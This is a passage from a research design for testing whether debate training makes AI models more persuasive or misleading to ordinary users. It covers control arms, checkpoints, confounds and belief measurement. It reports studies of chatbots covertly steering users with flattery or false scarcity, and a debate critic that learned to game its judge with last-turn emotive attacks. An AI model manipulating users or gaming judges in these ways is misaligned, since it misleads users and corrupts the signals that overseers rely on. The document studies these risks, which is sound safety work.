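| No change in persuasion under either prompt, or in user accuracy | Debate training made no important difference to users | Both expectations |
| More persuasion only when instructed, with no change in user accuracy | The model gained an ability that it does not use unasked | Both expectations about ordinary chats, though someone could still misuse the ability |
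| More uninstructed persuasion, with no change in user accuracy | Persuasion transferred, without a net gain or loss in what users know | The optimistic expectation that users end up better informed |
| More uninstructed persuasion and better user accuracy | The model became more convincing and left users better informed | The pessimistic expectation, unless its wrong answers also mislead more |
| More uninstructed persuasion and worse user accuracy | Debate training made the assistant more misleading | The optimistic expectation |
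| Better user accuracy without more uninstructed persuasion | The model's answers probably improved | The pessimistic expectation |

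## Which models should be compared?

A difference between two assistants is evidence about debate training only if they are otherwise similar. Comparing a debate-trained model with a commercial assistant is therefore a poor test, because the commercial assistant learned from different data, for longer and with different rewards. It may also be more accurate, write longer answers or refuse to discuss some topics, and any of these could change how much it persuades users.

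Hackenburg and colleagues measured such differences between two releases of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which they assumed were the same size and differed only in the later stages of training. When instructed to persuade, the newer release moved people 3.5 points further than the older one, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. Differences that large could easily obscure a modest effect of debate training.

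They also gave a set of open models identical chat tuning on 100,000 conversations. Among these models, persuasion rose by 1.83 points for every tenfold increase in the computing used for initial training. Among models that developers had tuned in their own ways, the estimate was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Matching the tuning may have revealed a pattern that differences in tuning hid in the second group.

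### Six models from one checkpoint

Every model in the study should start from the same checkpoint, a saved version of one model, and get identical chat tuning at the end. They should differ only in the training between those two points. Each arm of the experiment is a group of participants who talk to one of the models.

The simplest control is the starting model with only chat tuning. Comparing the debate-trained model with this control shows the total effect of adding a debate stage, but not which part of the stage caused it. The stage may combine imitating debate speeches, practising on a set of questions and earning reward from a judge. Additional controls can separate the effects of these parts.

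One arm only imitates debate transcripts, which alone could teach it persuasive habits. Of the 2,574 speeches that Arnesen and colleagues used to teach their debaters, 2,010 came from a version of GPT-4 Turbo that picked the best of 32 attempts. The other four models should all continue from this transcript-trained model. Arnesen and colleagues instead gave debaters and consultants different speeches to imitate, so the two already differed before reward training began. If the starting model can debate from a prompt alone, researchers can drop the transcript stage for every arm.

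In the verified-answers arm, the model practises on the same questions but is rewarded for matching an answer key, with nobody to convince. Comparing it with the transcript-trained model shows the effect of rewarded practice alone. Using this arm as the only control would be risky because the key checks only the final answer, so the model isn't rewarded for explaining it well. A debate-trained model could then look persuasive only because the control had become worse at explaining its answers.

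In the single-model arm, the model has no opponent and earns reward by convincing the judge of its own answer. Comparing this arm with the verified-answers arm shows the effect of replacing the answer key with a judge that can make mistakes. The consultancy arm is the same as the single-model arm, except that researchers assign the answer, which is wrong half the time. Comparing the consultancy and single-model arms shows the effect of having to defend assigned answers.

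The debate arm adds a critic to the single-model arm and keeps the same judge, so the difference between the two arms is the critic's effect. This comparison assumes that the solver chooses its own answer, as in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues. For debates with assigned sides, the consultancy arm is the proper comparison.

The choice of control can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the starting model shifts users' views by 4 points, the single-model version by 7 and the debate-trained version by 5. Debate training has then made the assistant more persuasive than the starting model, but less persuasive than training a single model against the judge would have. The single-model version is the closest to a matched control, but researchers should also report the difference from the starting model, because comparing only the two trained versions would hide any gain in persuasion that both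 kinds of training produce.

### Solver, critic or both

A debate-trained model has usually practised both defending answers and criticising them. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, expect that a deployed model would typically give its proposal with no debate afterwards. But the critic they trained on mathematics problems learned habits that would be undesirable in an assistant. In the longer version of their debate, it would first say that a solution appeared correct, then, in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply, declare it incorrect in strong emotive language. If that habit survives in the network shared by both roles, the assistant could talk a user out of a sound plan even though its own answers have improved.

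To find out which role matters, researchers can train the solver and the critic as separate networks that compete with each other. The solver network is then trained against a critic but not trained to criticise. Comparing it with the single-model arm isolates the effect of being criticised, and comparing it with the usual two-role model shows what training as a critic adds. The critic network, after the same chat tuning, shows the effect of training in criticism alone. Kenton and colleagues point out that separate weights double the memory required. They also suspect that the two roles interfere with each other when they share a network, so the separate effects need not add up to the combined one.

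Training the solver against a fixed critic would take less compute, but the evidence on fixed critics conflicts. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, debate with a frozen critic did no better than training with no critic. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) reports that a fixed critic was usually enough. The team sampled many solutions and criticisms and favoured those that did best with the judge, which let them vary how strongly they selected each one independently. Adding a critic generally made the chosen solutions more accurate, but selecting the critic's strongest objections made almost no further difference. Arcadia's main experiments covered 28 questions and changed no model's weights, so the runs by Kenton and colleagues are closer to what this study would do. With a fixed critic, the debate arm might therefore differ little from the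 single-model arm.

### What has to be equal

All the models should practise on the same questions, and the solver and judge should have the same material in every arm. Researchers should also check the starting model, because every arm inherits its faults. Chandna and colleagues found that the starting model Wen and colleagues released for the reading questions chose answer B 88.5% of the time. When they repeated the original training, the resulting models gave the same letter about 98% of the time. Comparing models like these could show little about how training affects the use of evidence.

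Two models trained for the same number of steps can receive different amounts of training. In the debate runs by Kenton and colleagues, the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was a quarter of the rate in the single-model runs, and only about half of each batch trained the solver's answers. A crude estimate is that the solver got an eighth as much training per step, though the critic's half of the batch was also changing the same network. Researchers can equalise the number of rewarded solver answers, the number of updates or the total computing, but hardly all three at once. Rewarded solver answers are a sensible default because each one trains the model to convince the judge. If researchers save checkpoints, they can repeat the comparison under the other two rules.

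A separate comparison should test whether any difference comes from the extra computing that debate uses. Arcadia Alignment gave a solver working alone a thinking budget as long as the longest critique and rebuttal. Debate still produced more accurate solutions to programming problems and visual puzzles, but the extra thinking worked better on formal proofs.

Two models can get the same amount of training and still move different distances from the starting model. A common measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

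*D* = average of log [π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)],

where π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the trained model gives reply *y* to prompt *x*, and π₀(*y*|*x*) is the probability under the starting model. The average runs over replies written by the trained model. If the two models give every reply the same probability, *D* is zero. Researchers should measure it on ordinary user requests, because a model may change a great deal in debates and hardly at all elsewhere. Using the same penalty for straying from the start does not guarantee equal distances. Arnesen and colleagues set the penalty at 0.5 for both debaters and consultants but multiplied the judge's confidence by 7 for debaters and 10 for consultants.

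Matching models on distance can also remove part of the effect, because debate training may influence users by changing ordinary replies more than other training does. The main comparison should therefore equalise what researchers control, such as questions, rewarded answers and chat tuning. A secondary comparison can use checkpoints at equal distances. Researchers should also report accuracy and refusals as results rather than match models on them, since debate training may change both.

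Differences in the effort spent tuning each arm are easy to overlook. Wells and colleagues acknowledge that they worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for their single-model arm, which they call consultancy. Arnesen and colleagues lowered the learning rate in the second round of debate training because it produced a stronger debater, but they found no such benefit for consultants, so identical settings would have put one of them at a disadvantage. It is fairer to give every arm the same budget for finding good settings.

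### Before or after chat tuning

Chat tuning teaches a model to behave as an assistant, by having it imitate good conversations or by rewarding replies that people like. If the deployed assistant would go through chat tuning, the main test should come after it. A model that has had debate training but no chat tuning afterward may address a judge or present holiday advice like a proof, and participants would then be reacting to its odd style.

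If the study finds no effect, though, researchers won't know whether the debate training never had one or the chat tuning removed it. Neither Arnesen and colleagues nor Kenton and colleagues tested this. A smaller study of the same models before chat tuning would help, especially if it found an effect that disappeared after tuning. In that case, if the debate-trained model is still more persuasive than the comparison model when told to persuade, the skill has survived and the tuning has only stopped the model from using it unasked. If that difference has disappeared too, the skill has probably faded, though another prompt might still bring it back.

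Chat tuning could also strengthen the effect. If the tuning rewards replies that people like, a model that is already good at sounding convincing may be rewarded more for it. The cleanest design is to train every model to imitate the same fixed set of conversations, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with their open models. A follow-up could use ratings, which would be closer to commercial practice, but models that reply differently could then be trained differently.

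Debate training can also come after chat tuning. Arnesen et al. and Wells et al. both started from models that could already follow instructions and trained them to debate last. If a developer planned to deploy such a model without further tuning, the realistic version to test would be the one straight after debate training.

Ordinary instruction examples mixed into debate training may also affect the result. If they help a model confine its arguing to debates, a study that includes them could find less transfer than one that doesn't. Arnesen and colleagues used 1,716 such examples alongside their 2,574 debate speeches, but only in the imitation stage. The mix has to be the same in every arm, though with enough money researchers could train the debate and single-model arms both with and without it. If debate training affected users only when the mix was left out, developers could prevent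 the effect by including it.

### Doses and repeated runs

If debate training affects users, more of it should usually affect them more. Researchers can save checkpoints during training, give each the same chat tuning, and compare each one with a control checkpoint that has had the same amount of training. A steady rise in the difference would be good evidence that the debating is responsible. A jump at the first checkpoint with no further change would suggest that the cause is something the model learned quickly, such as a new format.

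Evenly spaced checkpoints may miss most of the learning. Kenton and colleagues pitted solvers and critics against slightly earlier and later versions of each other. The critic improved consistently over roughly the first 25% of training and the solver up to about 40%, so checkpoints at 50%, 75% and 100% would probably be much alike. Spacing them by skill would be better, for example by the share of debates won against a fixed set of opponents. In Arnesen and colleagues' work, the win rate against other checkpoints rose from 31% before the reward training to 67% at the end, a range wide enough to choose several checkpoints that differ in skill.

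The accuracy of the single-model control can peak and then fall during training, so debate may look better at the final checkpoint only because the control has got worse. The study should compare the models at their peak accuracy and again at the end of training. The peak comparison is fairer to the single-model method, but the final versions may be closer to what a developer would deploy.

Checkpoints from one training run share the same random variation, so a smooth curve across them is not a replication. Researchers need to repeat the whole procedure, including the chat tuning, from new random seeds. Wells and colleagues report a single seed, and the four debate runs that Kenton and colleagues pooled differed in word limit or prompt. Repeating the procedure takes a lot of computing even with small models. Each of Chandna and colleagues' reruns with full-length stories took about three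 days on eight A100 processors. Best-of-N selection can help researchers choose a debate format beforehand, but its effects can't carry over into a chat because it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

### Length and factual density

Debate training may lead an assistant to write longer answers with more facts, as Arnesen and colleagues' debaters suggest by quoting more heavily. It could also make answers shorter, since the critics in Kenton and colleagues' experiments practised under limits of 150 words or less. Either change could affect how persuasive the assistant is. Across the persuasion strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion among all their conditions.

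If debate training makes answers longer and the longer answers persuade people, length is a mediator, part of how the training has its effect. It is not a confounder, an outside factor that distorts the comparison and needs adjusting for. A confounder would have to influence both which model a person talks to and what that person ends up believing, and random assignment prevents length from influencing which model a person talks to. The exception is a difference that researchers introduced themselves, such as a penalty for long answers in only one arm. The critic's word limit is a borderline case, but it probably counts as part of debate training because the critic dominated the game without it.

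The first comparison should measure the total effect, with each model writing as it normally would, because that is the effect users would experience. A second comparison can fix the number of replies and tell both models to keep each one under, say, 120 words. If the total effect is 3 points and the capped effect is 1, much of the influence probably depended on the extra length or the content it allowed. The remaining point is not the "true" effect, because a model that normally writes 300 words has to cut far more than one that writes 150. It may cut the caveats first, which could make it more misleading.

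Capping the length of replies is better than adjusting for length afterwards. Long replies often go to users who ask hard questions or keep the conversation going. If the debate-trained model writes at length for everyone and the control does so only for these users, then a comparison of chats of equal length will compare different kinds of users.

Length and factual density should also be varied separately. Hackenburg and colleagues use "information density" for the number of claims per conversation, so a long chat can score highly even if each reply contains few claims. Researchers could ask for short or long replies with few or many factual claims, and randomly assign participants to the four combinations. The number of claims may explain less than the 44% suggests. Among the open models, selecting replies with a reward model added 1.15 claims and 2.32 points of persuasion. At 0.30 points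 per claim, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. This estimate is rough because the 0.30 comes from comparing prompts that also differed in other ways.

### The full set and a cheaper version

The table lists the six main arms and the two optional ones. All of them end with the same chat tuning.

| Arm | Training before chat tuning | Compare with | What the difference shows | In the three-arm version? |
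|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | – | – | Yes |
| Transcripts only | Imitates debate speeches | Starting model | Effect of imitating debate | No |
| Verified answers | Reward from an answer key | Transcripts only | Effect of rewarded practice on the questions | No |
| Single-model | Reward for convincing the judge of its own answer | Verified answers | Effect of replacing the key with a fallible judge | Yes |
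| Consultancy | Reward for convincing the judge of an assigned answer | Single-model | Effect of defending assigned answers | No |
| Debate | Same judge, with one network as solver and critic | Single-model; starting model | Effect of adding an opponent and practice as a critic; total effect of the debate stage | Yes |
| Solver only (optional) | Solver's separate network | Single-model | Effect of facing a critic | No |
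| Critic only (optional) | Critic's separate network | Transcripts only | Effect of practice as a critic | No |

The three-arm version skips the transcript stage and needs only two kinds of reward training. It helps a developer decide whether to add a debate stage and whether training against a judge should include an opponent. But if the debate and single-model versions are both more persuasive than the starting model, it can't show whether the judge's reward caused this or whether any further practice on the questions would have had the same effect.

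The verified-answers model would be the best fourth arm because it gets that practice without a judge. Kenton and colleagues have already trained debate, single-model and verified-answers versions of one starting model. A laboratory with a similar set of models could give them identical chat tuning, add the starting model and begin recruiting participants.

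## Who should take part, and what should they ask the assistant?

Participants should be ordinary adults who already use chat assistants, because they are the people a debate-trained assistant would reach. Researchers shouldn't select them for their skill at spotting errors or train them to evaluate answers. Participants shouldn't know that the study is about debate training or which model they are using.

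Participants can know that they are talking to an AI, since users normally do. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) told people they would be using a chatbot but didn't draw attention to how it framed its arguments. This was meant to limit demand effects, where participants guess what a study is looking for and adjust their answers. The study also admitted only people with a basic knowledge of AI. A study of debate training shouldn't copy that rule, because people who know little about AI may be the most likely to believe what an assistant tells them. A better eligibility test would be whether someone has used an assistant in the past month.

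### Recruiting online

Online panels such as Prolific, whose members are paid to take part in research, can supply thousands of such people. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an experiment about immigration policy with 5,198 of them. Panel members aren't quite typical users, though. Of the 1,035 people whom Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues recruited in the US and UK for *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), 72% said they used AI frequently or daily. Researchers can set quotas for age, education and frequency of AI use. They should also turn away people who have recently taken part in another persuasion experiment, since they may suspect the assistant of having an agenda.

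Attention checks are questions with an obvious answer that catch people who click without reading. They should come before random assignment. If the debate-trained model writes longer answers, for example, its users might get tired and fail a check at the end. Removing them would leave that group with more patient people than the control group, so the two groups would no longer be comparable.

Some participants will consult another AI. They may paste a factual question into ChatGPT, and the outside answer then shrinks any difference between the two models. They may also let it write their side of the chat, which leaves that chat without a human user. Researchers can ask people to work without other tools, block pasting in the chat window and record when someone leaves the page. They can also ask participants afterwards whether they used other tools, and promise that an honest answer won't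 affect payment.

The main analysis should keep participants who admit to checking the assistant's claims, and report how many there were in each group. An assistant that sounds doubtful may lead more people to check, and that is one of the ways debate training could affect users.

Effects may also differ between countries. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), chatbots moved supporters of Donald Trump almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, but moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points. The elections and candidates also differed, so nationality may not be the reason. A first study can cover only one or two countries if it limits its conclusions to them. When researchers add a country, they should randomly divide people there between the two models, so they can estimate the effect of debate training in each country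 separately. A country where people use assistants in another language would be especially useful to add, because habits learned in English debates may not fully carry over.

### What the prompt should leave out

Whatever participants talk about, the uninstructed assistant can have nearly the same prompt: "You are a helpful assistant. Help the user with whatever they ask." The prompt shouldn't name a position, mention persuasion or tell the model to keep the conversation going.

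The prompt also shouldn't tell the model to be neutral or accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told models to argue for or against conspiracy theories and allowed them to lie. The models changed beliefs substantially in both directions. When the researchers also told the models to give only accurate information, they became far less effective at promoting conspiracies. A similar instruction could suppress a misleading habit in the debate-trained model, and the study would then find no difference from the control.

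If the developer's real assistant has such a line in its prompt, a second version of the test should include it. If adding the line removes the effect, the developer would have an easy remedy.

### Factual questions

Questions with known answers are the best way to find out whether debate training leaves users better or worse informed. A participant rates how likely a claim is to be true, asks the assistant about it, then rates the claim again. The prompt needs no additions and shouldn't contain the answer.

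Participants should ask about things they are unsure of, so that their beliefs can move either way. Costello and colleagues, for example, had each of their 3,996 participants discuss a conspiracy theory that the person was uncertain about.

The assistant also has to give enough wrong answers to show whether people resist them. If it answers 98% of questions correctly, 1,000 chats will contain only about 20 wrong answers, which is too few. Researchers could choose questions that the starting model gets wrong about 30% of the time, which would give roughly 300. Users would then see more errors than they normally do, so researchers should report the results for right and wrong answers separately. Weighting those results by the error rate in ordinary use would give a realistic average.

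The study should use many different questions, because a handful might happen to suit the way one model argues. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, models were told to persuade, and their strategies for the content of an argument varied strongly from one question to another, while their social strategies and deception hardly varied.

A small extra group can chat about something unrelated. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on reducing conspiracy beliefs, control participants discussed the American medical system, firefighters, or cats and dogs. Any change in this group's beliefs comes from answering the same question twice or from the experience of chatting. Researchers can compare the two models without this group, but they need it to tell whether either assistant informs people at all.

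If an assistant gives the right answer but a slanted account, a single rating of the claim won't reveal the slant. Participants also have little at stake, so they may accept an answer they would have checked before spending money.

### Practical advice

Asking participants to choose between options, one of which is best, can reveal a slant in what the assistant mentions. For example, a participant might choose one of three phone contracts for a fictional customer who uses a lot of data and goes abroad twice a year. One contract is cheapest for this customer, but working out which one takes some effort. An assistant could truthfully praise another contract's low monthly fee and never mention its roaming charges.

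Here the prompt should also include the details of all three contracts, in random order and with no recommendation. Both models need the same details, or one may give better advice only because it has more information.

Participants' satisfaction doesn't reliably show whether they chose the better option. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, people a chatbot had tried to steer valued the products they picked at least as much as people who chose without that pressure. Even when the researchers labelled the sponsored products and warned participants that the chatbot would promote some of them, 55.5% chose a sponsored product.

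Real money makes a choice more serious, but it may also make behaviour harder to change. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision first with ChatGPT and some with another person, but neither kind of advice changed how they split the money. A study should measure beliefs as well as choices like this, because measuring only the choices could miss a real change in belief.

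The main weakness of a choice with a calculable answer is that people often want advice on questions that don't have one. Shen and colleagues came closer to ordinary requests by having participants pick a question they might plausibly ask a chatbot, such as whether to start investing, and discuss it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. The questions covered careers, money, privacy, health and relationships.

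In four of the six conditions, GPT-4o had a hidden incentive and was prompted to steer the user secretly. The incentive could be harmful, such as making the user dependent on the chatbot or encouraging spending, or prosocial, such as supporting the user's independence. At each turn, the model could use or ignore three suggested manipulative tactics, such as flattery or false scarcity. In the other two conditions, it had no incentive and was prompted to be neutral. Only some versions tailored their replies to the participant's personality and values.

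Before and after the chat, participants rated a belief that the researchers had matched to the incentive. For the investing question, the belief was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even at high risk. A harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds that a participant moved towards the harmful belief. Across all the conditions, ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points out of 100, ignoring direction, but the median change with direction included was close to zero. A good deal of the movement therefore cancelled out, and some of it was probably noise.

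Shen and colleagues also applied nine automatic ratings of persuasion, manipulation and honesty to the conversations. Only the overall persuasiveness score correlated significantly with how far beliefs moved, and the correlation was weak (0.14), so such ratings can't replace asking people what they believe.

A study of debate training could borrow the everyday questions and drop the incentives and tactics, but it would need a different neutral prompt. Shen and colleagues used theirs to tell GPT-4o to give balanced pros and cons and not to push the user towards any decision, which could hide a habit of pushing that debate training might have left. Because the assistant would have no assigned incentive for the belief statements to match, they should also cover several directions in which its advice could lean. Even then, a shift in a user's belief about investing would show that the assistant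 had influenced them, but not whether they were worse off.

### Contested opinions

An assistant can change people's minds even on questions that have no correct answer. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports spoken conversations with several versions of a model, some of which had a stance and one of which was non-directive. Every version, including the non-directive one, shifted opinions relative to a control group. The non-directive version had a stronger effect on people who initially disagreed with the model.

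Contested opinions are therefore a sensitive test of whether debate training makes an assistant more persuasive when nobody has asked it to persuade. They can also show whether the assistant pushes people further in the direction they already favoured. But they can't show whether users ended up closer to the truth. One side of a topic may also be easier to argue. The voice model moved opinions by 0.96 points when it took the stance that things had "not gone far enough", but by only 0.38 points the other way when it took the stance that they had gone "too far".

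The assistant's prompt should not assign it a stance. The instructions to participants matter just as much, because a user who types "convince me" has asked for persuasion. A suitable instruction would be "Ask anything that would help you decide what you think." Some people will still request a one-sided case, and their conversations should stay in the analysis because the assistant's earlier replies may have prompted the request.

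### Free use

In free use, people bring their own tasks, and the assistant has its ordinary prompt, which doesn't mention the study. Of these settings, only this one shows how often an assistant has a chance to influence people. Someone who mostly asks for recipes and help with spreadsheets may give it very few chances.

The drawback is that participants ask different questions. One asks about a rash and another about a cover letter, so researchers can't average their beliefs about either. Researchers could easily miss a small effect on each of many topics.

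Assigned everyday tasks are a workable compromise. In one part of *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants drafted emails without help, then revised them after feedback from an assistant that was not allowed to write the email itself. Researchers could compare the two drafts to see which suggestions people adopted. Inside Retail's *Has a chatbot slipped an ad into its response* describes an experiment in which 179 people did ordinary online tasks with one of three chatbots, without knowing the study was about advertising. Half of those who received advertising in the replies said they hadn't noticed it. A chatbot can evidently influence people during tasks that don't look like persuasion, although the researchers in this experiment had built that influence in.

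Studying a commercial product would be even more realistic, but harder to control. In *ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (CITP Blog, 2026), Princeton researchers used a web extension to send political questions through 167 people's own ChatGPT accounts, with memory on and off. Memory changed the political slant of the answers by more than the normal variation between repeated answers. The product also behaved differently in an earlier round of the audit. It named a better-matching candidate in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice before the US midterm elections, and in 34 of 616 afterwards.

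A study of debate training should therefore run fixed versions of its own models and start with memory off. A later trial can turn memory on, as long as both models have the same kind.

### From paid chats to everyday use

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, observe that most research on AI persuasion measures the attitudes of participants who have to encounter the message. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, thinks persuading people is easy and getting their attention is much harder. For example, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one political firm sent over 3 million messages and got about 35,000 conversations, a little over one per hundred messages.

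This objection is weaker for an assistant, because its users start the conversation and want an answer. Paid participants also don't talk only because they have to. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could stop after two turns without losing any pay, but their conversations lasted an average of seven turns and nine minutes. However, participants in a paid study still have to discuss an assigned question, which many of them would never have raised.

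In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single, overtly persuasive conversation.

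Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), while the single overt conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, since chatbots can't force users into overt persuasion.

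Timing may explain part of the gap. The overt conversation came after the period of ordinary use, so its effect may have had less time to fade. In one study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of a conversation's immediate effect remained after a month. If the same held here, the overt effect of 0.36 would shrink to between 0.13 and 0.15, still about four times the covert effect.

The average effect in the covert group also depends on how many people ever discussed the policy. Let *q* be the share who did and *e* the effect on them. If the chatbot had no effect on anyone else, the average effect is *qe*. If *q* was 10%, an average of 0.034 would mean an effect of 0.34 on the people who discussed the policy, almost as large as that of the overt conversation. This would suggest that the assistant persuades well but rarely had the chance to. If *q* was 100%, the effect on those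 people was only 0.034, so the covert arguments themselves were very weak.

The experiment is a good reason not to use the result of a single session to predict how debate training will affect users over time. A model that moves users' views 3 points in an assigned chat might hardly change them over two months of normal use.

But the experiment doesn't show that debate training would be harmless. Kalla configured the covert chatbot to argue about one policy, and always against the user's view. A debate-trained assistant would have no such instructions. It might have less effect on users' views of that policy, or it might agree with users. Any habit it did have could appear in answers about medicine, money and holidays, where a question on economic policy wouldn't detect it. People may also be easier to mislead about facts on which they have no opinion yet.

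Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more broadly that persuasion in studies has not translated into persuasion in the real world. He reasons that if AI were so persuasive, we should see its effects by now, since every campaign and intelligence agency has access to it. This is a fair point about deliberate mass persuasion, but it applies less to assistants that give slightly slanted advice, because nobody would see the difference without a control group.

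### A sequence of studies

The first study should be a controlled session of about 20 minutes. The main tasks should be factual questions and practical choices, with some contested opinions added. This is the easiest way to find out whether debate training changes anything when people do discuss the topic. The study should also include the instructed versions of the models, because if an effect appears only under instruction, a long trial of ordinary use would be less urgent.

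If the session finds an effect, or can't rule out one large enough to matter, the next step is a trial of perhaps two weeks. Participants would use one of the models for their own tasks and also bring it one assigned question every few days. The assigned questions provide some outcomes that can be measured for everyone. Participants' other conversations show which subjects they raise unprompted, which gives an estimate of *q* before anyone pays for a longer trial.

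A trial of eight weeks or more can then test whether small effects build up as people come to rely on the assistant. Researchers should fix the list of topics beforehand and question everyone about all of them. If they asked people only about topics that had come up in their chats, the two groups might answer different questions, because an assistant can influence what its users ask next. At the end, some participants from each group should be assigned a conversation about one of the listed topics with the model they have been using. If the debate-trained model has a larger effect than the control in that conversation but did not in the earlier weeks, the likely explanation is that it had too few opportunities to influence people during those weeks.

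A clear null result in the first session would make the longer trials less urgent, but they would still have some value. Participants may still double-check an assistant's answers after using it for 20 minutes, but may stop once they have found it reliable for two months.

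## How should changes in belief and behaviour be measured?

A first session should measure both what participants say they believe after talking to the assistant and what they do. Beliefs are easier to measure, and every participant can report one, but an assistant may change people's stated beliefs without changing their behaviour, or the reverse.

### Rating a belief

Studies usually measure belief with a slider from 0 to 100. In *Just the Facts*, each participant read a statement of a conspiracy theory they found credible and rated their confidence that it was true, from 0 ("Definitely false") through 50 ("Uncertain") to 100 ("Definitely true"). They rated the same statement again after the chat. A slider can show partial changes of mind, such as a fall from 80 to 65, that a yes-or-no question would miss.

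Akbulut and colleagues also used a 0–100 scale in their manipulation experiments, but reduced it to two categories. They counted whether people crossed the midpoint towards the model's goal, or moved further in a direction they already favoured. This rule counts a move from 49 to 51 as a change of mind, but not a move from 5 to 45. Such categories are useful for explaining a result, but a study looking for a small effect should keep the full scale for its main analysis.

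An answer on a single slider is noisy. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), which compared AI with elite debaters, averaged three 0–100 items about each policy. If the random errors in the three answers are independent, the average has a third of the error variance of one answer. A study of debate training could word each factual claim in two or three ways, including once in the negative to detect participants who agree with everything.

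For factual claims, the slider already partly measures confidence, since a rating of 95 expresses more certainty than a rating of 70. But a rating of 50 can mean that someone has no idea or that they know of strong evidence on both sides. A second question, such as "How likely is it that you would change this rating if you looked into it further?", can distinguish these cases. This question is more important for contested opinions, because an assistant might make a user's tentative support for a policy firm without moving their rating from 70.

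### Why the change needs a control group

The simplest way to measure change is to subtract the first rating from the second. On its own, this difference is a poor measure of the assistant's effect, because people also change without it. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), distress scores a month later had fallen by 9.84 points among people who had used a chatbot and by 7.26 points in the control group, so about three-quarters of the improvement happened without the chatbot. Among people who answered both follow-ups, scores fell further between one week and one month, by 1.46 points in the chatbot group and 2.58 points in the control group, so the chatbot group's further improvement is not evidence of a growing benefit.

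Selecting participants by their first rating adds another source of change. *Just the Facts* admitted only people who rated their conspiracy theory at 50 or above. Some of them will have given a higher number than they would on most days, so their second rating tends to be lower whatever happens in between, an effect called regression to the mean. In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after a chat about the theory and by 1.4 points after a chat about something else, so the treatment effect was about 13 points.

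Comparing the average change in the group using the debate-trained model with that in the group using its matched control cancels out anything that moves both groups equally. With random assignment, comparing the second ratings alone would also be fair, but using the first ratings makes the estimate more precise. If the two ratings correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first removes about half (0.7²) of the variance in the second.

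The control group is just as important in a longer trial. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots used personal information about the participant, while the control chatbot remembered nothing between sessions. Changes in how competent, useful and close the AI seemed came more from repeated use than from personalisation. Without the control chatbot, the researchers would have attributed these changes to personalisation. In a two-week trial of a debate-trained assistant with no control group, researchers could easily mistake the effects of repeated use for effects of the training.

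Participants who quit during the chat don't give a second rating. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, 5.1% of people in the conspiracy dialogues dropped out, compared with 2.4% in the control group. *Just the Facts* repeated the analysis assuming that these people's beliefs hadn't changed, which lowered the estimated effect by about half a point, to 12.5 points. That correction hardly matters for an effect so large, but it would matter a great deal if the whole effect of debate training were one point.

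### Asking first can change the answer

The first rating can influence the second. A repeated question may alert people to what the researchers are testing, or people may feel they should stick to their first answer. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automated nuclear weapons, discusses both problems in survey experiments. It cites experiments by Mummolo and Peterson (2019), who varied how much participants knew about the researchers' aims and found that this made little difference. It also argues that pressure to be consistent would only make an effect harder to find.

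That is reassuring when a study finds an effect. But if a study finds no effect, a developer might treat the result as permission to deploy a debate-trained model, and in that case using a method that misses small effects is not cautious.

*Just the Facts* tested whether the timing of the first rating matters. Participants normally described their theory, wrote about the evidence for it and then rated their belief in it. Because writing about the evidence might expose gaps in it and change the first rating, the study had 137 people give their rating before the evidence question and compared them with 333 who followed the usual order. The average starting ratings were 82.5 and 80.5, a difference that could be due to chance. After the chat, belief fell by 10.3 points in the first group and 10.9 in the second. After adjusting for starting beliefs, the difference between the groups was −0.79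 points, with a 95% interval from −4.86 to 3.36.

The timing of the rating therefore doesn't explain most of the fall in belief. But the comparison could reliably detect only gaps of at least about 6 or 7 points, more than half the size of the fall, and debate training might change beliefs by much less. Both groups also rated the theory before the chat, so the test can't show what happens without that first rating.

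A study of debate training can test whether asking participants to rate their belief at the start affects the results by leaving out that first rating for a random quarter of each group. If the difference between the two models is similar with and without the first rating, asking for it probably had little effect on the comparison. Researchers could also ask for the first rating several days earlier, among unrelated questions, so that fewer people remember their answer. This costs more, and some participants won't come back.

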